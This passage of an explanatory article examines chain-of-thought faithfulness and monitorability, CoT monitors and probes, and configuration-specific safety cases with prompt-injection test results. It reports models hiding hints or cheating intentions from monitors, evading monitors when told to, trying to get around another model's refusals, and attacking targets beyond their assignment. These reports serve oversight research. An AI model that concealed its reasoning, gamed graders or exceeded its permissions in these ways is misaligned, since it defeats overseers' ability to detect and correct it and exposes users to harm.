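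Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and those of DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. When the hint said the answer came from unauthorised access to a computer system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Still, Wang cites studies in which reasoning models mentioned such influences more often than non-reasoning models did.

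OpenAI's tests of Astra include a newer version of the experiment, in which a monitor model reads Astra's chain of thought and judges whether the hint affected the answer. The scores measure whether the monitor detects the hint's influence rather than whether Astra admits it, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's percentages. On one set of health questions, the hint shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought, even when long, contained reasons that seemed independent of the hint. Astra's final answers cited the hint more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a reader could sometimes learn more about the hint's influence from the answer than from the reasoning before it.

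### Can a text be faithful if it leaves out the hint?

A chain of thought can leave out the hint and still contain the steps that led to the answer. The professor's opinion might lead the model to look for an argument for C. If it finds a good one and answers C because of it, the text accurately gives the argument but omits why the model looked for it. Similarly, a juror may take a piece of evidence seriously because the lawyer seemed confident, and then sincerely cite the evidence as her reason.

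To separate this case from a made-up justification, researchers could keep the chain of thought written with the hint, delete the hint from the question and let the model answer from the same text. If it still answers C, the written argument is enough to produce the answer. If it goes back to A, the hint was probably affecting the answer in some way other than through the text.

The objection shows that a low admission rate isn't proof that models invent their reasoning. But an incomplete account can still mislead someone deciding whether to trust the answer. If a doctor recommends a drug for sound medical reasons but considered it only because the manufacturer paid for her holiday, the patient would want to know about the holiday. The hint test is therefore a good test of whether readers would learn about an improper influence, but a weaker test of whether the written steps helped produce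 the answer.

### When the model has to write

A model can copy a professor's answer in a single forward pass, so it can use the hint without writing anything about it. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that this makes the hint test a poor guide to more serious cases. They distinguish a chain of thought that rationalises an answer from one that performs a computation the model needs. When they made the unwanted behaviour hard enough to require written steps, the models had much more trouble hiding it from a monitor.

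For example, a hint might give the right option as the remainder when a very large product is divided by four. A model that can't work this out in one pass has to write down the calculation, which shows that it used the hint. The argument relies on the same limit on depth that makes written steps useful in long problems.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), written by researchers from several companies and research institutes, makes a similar case. It argues that models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks and tend to do so on easier ones even when they don't have to. It calls monitoring this written reasoning valuable but "fragile".

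Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. The chain of thought can be incomplete and still be enough for a monitor, for example if it leaves out half of the model's reasons but includes a plan to delete the logs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

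The argument from necessity has two weaknesses. First, many harmful actions are simple, and a model with permission to delete a database doesn't need to write out a plan to do it. Second, fewer tasks require written steps as networks become able to do more in a single pass.

### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

Both weaknesses matter more with Astra. When AISI tested it on competition mathematics without written steps, Astra solved half of the problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed half only on problems that would take about 3.6 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

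OpenAI scores a monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and clears 90% of everything else scores 0.72, and one that flags every run scores zero. The monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, worked under three conditions:

| What the monitor could read | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long texts |
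| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, which often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Some are nearly or completely empty. In several tests, the gap largely disappeared when OpenAI compared long texts of the same length. Part of the higher score for actions came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol rather than from evidence in Astra's output, which makes that score less encouraging.

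Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI tests this by giving a model a problem and an arbitrary rule for its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the rule 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it to evade a monitor. When instructed to avoid detection, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors on simpler tasks, but seemed unable to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require.

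OpenAI released Astra anyway because it behaved better than Sol in the company's tests. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But the monitor that assigned these flags relied on the chain of thought, and Astra's reasoning reveals less, so some of the difference could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

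This can't explain all of the improvement. In another test, OpenAI recorded whether the agent tried to get around a second model's refusal of a risky command. Sol tried in 5% of runs and Astra in none. That result depends on actions, which remain visible even when the chain of thought is short. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nevertheless concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

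### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

OpenAI avoids penalising a model in training for bad intentions in its chain of thought, because the penalty could teach the model to stop writing them down. Suppose two attempts at a programming task cheat in the same way, but only one has a chain of thought that mentions the cheating. A grader that checks the chain of thought penalises that attempt and rewards the other, so the next update makes hidden cheating more likely. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a model trained with such a penalty learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

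Once training rewards a model for satisfying the monitor, a clean report from that monitor is weaker evidence of good behaviour. Similarly, when a teacher gives pupils the exam questions in advance, their marks improve but the exam no longer measures what they know.

OpenAI hasn't always kept to this practice. It disclosed that some of its language-model graders had read the chain of thought during the training of recent models. Its announcement, reposted in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, said the company had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence of damage to monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, but relied on evidence that OpenAI had supplied.

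Avoiding direct pressure on the chain of thought doesn't guarantee that it will be readable. OpenAI is fairly confident that graders put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet Astra's control over that reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI doesn't yet know why. The pressure could be indirect. An algorithm such as GRPO reinforces the reasoning in a successful attempt even when the grader sees only the answer. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so learning to present answers well could also affect how a model writes its reasoning.

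### Reasoning that leaves no text

Some network designs could hide much more of the reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run their hidden states through the same layers several times before predicting a token. A 36-layer network that repeated all its layers four times would do 144 layers of work in sequence for every token. Results from the top layer could also return to the bottom without first becoming a word, which weakens the argument that complex reasoning has to appear in the text.

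The safety experts Fortune describes were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes didn't cause Astra's increased control over its reasoning.

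If all the reasoning happened in hidden states, monitors could still see what a system did. OpenAI's tests suggest that seeing its actions is enough to detect many highly destructive ones. It is much less useful for telling a deliberate failure from an honest one, because a wrong answer looks the same in both cases. Testers would also no longer see the kind of remark that led Apollo to discount its own results.

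Probes, the small classifiers that read hidden states, could fill part of the gap because they can run on every token, even if the model writes no reasoning. Wang cites experiments in which probes accurately recovered the situation described in the prompt even though the model's output was biased or manipulated. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI runs such classifiers while also monitoring the chain of thought.

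But a probe detects only what its designers trained it to detect. A deception probe produces a score, which doesn't show whom the model is deceiving or why. A person reading a chain of thought may notice a plan nobody thought to look for. Probes also need labelled examples, and models that researchers told to lie may not resemble a model that lies without being told to. As with early answers, finding a pattern doesn't show that the model is acting on it.

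False alarms are another difficulty, because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose it occurs in 34 of 54,218 tasks, and a probe detects 90% of these cases but also flags 1% of the harmless tasks. It will raise about 31 correct alarms and 542 false ones, so only about one alarm in 18 will be real. The probe is still useful if there is another way to tell which alarms are real. The written reasoning is one of the best ways to do this, so probes work better alongside a readable chain of thought than as a replacement for it.

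### A safety result applies to one configuration

Engineers in industries where failures can kill people often have to write a safety case, an argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Anthropic uses AISI's definition, which requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise describes safety cases as arguments about a particular context. A model alone can't have a safety case, because the argument depends on what the model is connected to and what it is allowed to do.

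Anthropic's tests of prompt injection show how much these details matter. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material that an agent reads, such as an email that tells it to forward the user's private messages. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The safeguards inspected the results from the agent's tools before the model acted on them. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with the number of scenarios in which at least one did in brackets:

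| Model and setting | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, no thinking | 17.44% (38) | 4.11% (26) |
| Opus 4.8, thinking | 7.03% (23) | 2.09% (15) |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 0.41% (8) | 0.18% (4) |
| Opus 5, thinking | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
| Mythos 5, thinking | 0.45% (8) | 0.41% (11) |

With thinking switched off, the safeguards lowered the attack success rate by more than 13 percentage points for Opus 4.8 and by less than a quarter of a point for Opus 5. Thinking made Opus 4.8 much harder to attack but didn't help Opus 5. With Mythos 5, attacks succeeded in slightly more scenarios when the safeguards were on, probably by chance, since only about 35 of 8,000 attempts succeeded either way. Testing only Opus 4.8 would have led to the wrong conclusions about the other two.

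The attacker is also part of the configuration. Gray Swan, which built the attacker, refined its attacks against earlier models and then reused them on the new ones. An attacker refined against Opus 5 might have done better.

The same model can resist attacks with one set of tools and be easy to attack with another. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. VentureBeat also reports that safeguards reduced successful attacks on a later model, Opus 4.8, from 31.5% to 0.5% in a browser.

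OpenAI found a similar interaction when it gave agents a policy about when to ask the user for approval. In deliberately difficult office tasks, the policy lowered the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. In another OpenAI test, adding a second model to review risky commands lowered Sol's rate from 22.0% to 4.3% and Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%. A company using Sol with these protections couldn't safely remove them just because Sol scored well with them. Removing them from Astra would increase harm less, at least on tasks like these.

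Even a change in the wording of the instructions can affect what a system does. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra went beyond its assignment and attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. AISI doesn't know how much Astra's suspicion that the exercise was a simulation affected either number.

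Running a model for longer can also expose new failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's earlier tests hadn't detected. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests and began monitoring whole runs before restoring limited use.

Developers who can't repeat every test after every change can reasonably save the full set for changes to the model, its tools or its permissions, and run a smaller set after minor updates. Some evidence carries over after a change. A model that rarely misbehaves without any protection will probably do well with stricter permissions, and a safeguard that works on several models may well work on the next. But a safeguard that helps one model may do almost nothing for another, as the Mythos 5 row shows.

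### Who can check each part

Nobody outside the developer can check everything. The main possibilities are:

| Part | Who can check it | What limits the check |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Users, experts or a program | Some answers can't be verified in time |
| Weights and hidden states | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public | Probes detect only what their designers look for |
| Chain of thought | The developer, and outside testers who get access | Users usually see a summary |
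| Training and graders | The developer | Outsiders depend on what it discloses |
| Tools and permissions | The company that builds or deploys the product | It may not know how the model behaves with them |
| Safeguards | Whoever runs them, and testers who can switch them off | Attackers adapt |

Even testers with special access work under tight limits. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its chain of thought on only two of them. AISI had no time to test how easily monitors could follow Astra when it worked as an agent. AISI also found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks, so a customer monitoring those summaries might have had little to read. OpenAI has published code and data from its monitorability tests so that other developers can run them, though some of the tests depend on private data.

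Models with the same weights can also need separate checks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Tests of the shared model are informative about both, but evidence that Fable's safeguards work does not apply to Mythos.

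A company that deploys an agent usually can't inspect the weights, the training or the full chain of thought, but it can control the agent's permissions. If an agent can read a mailbox but can't send anything, a successful prompt injection can't make it forward the messages, whichever model is running. The company can test that restriction itself without knowing how the model reasons. Restricting permissions can't protect a user from bad medical advice, though, because the harm comes from the answer itself.
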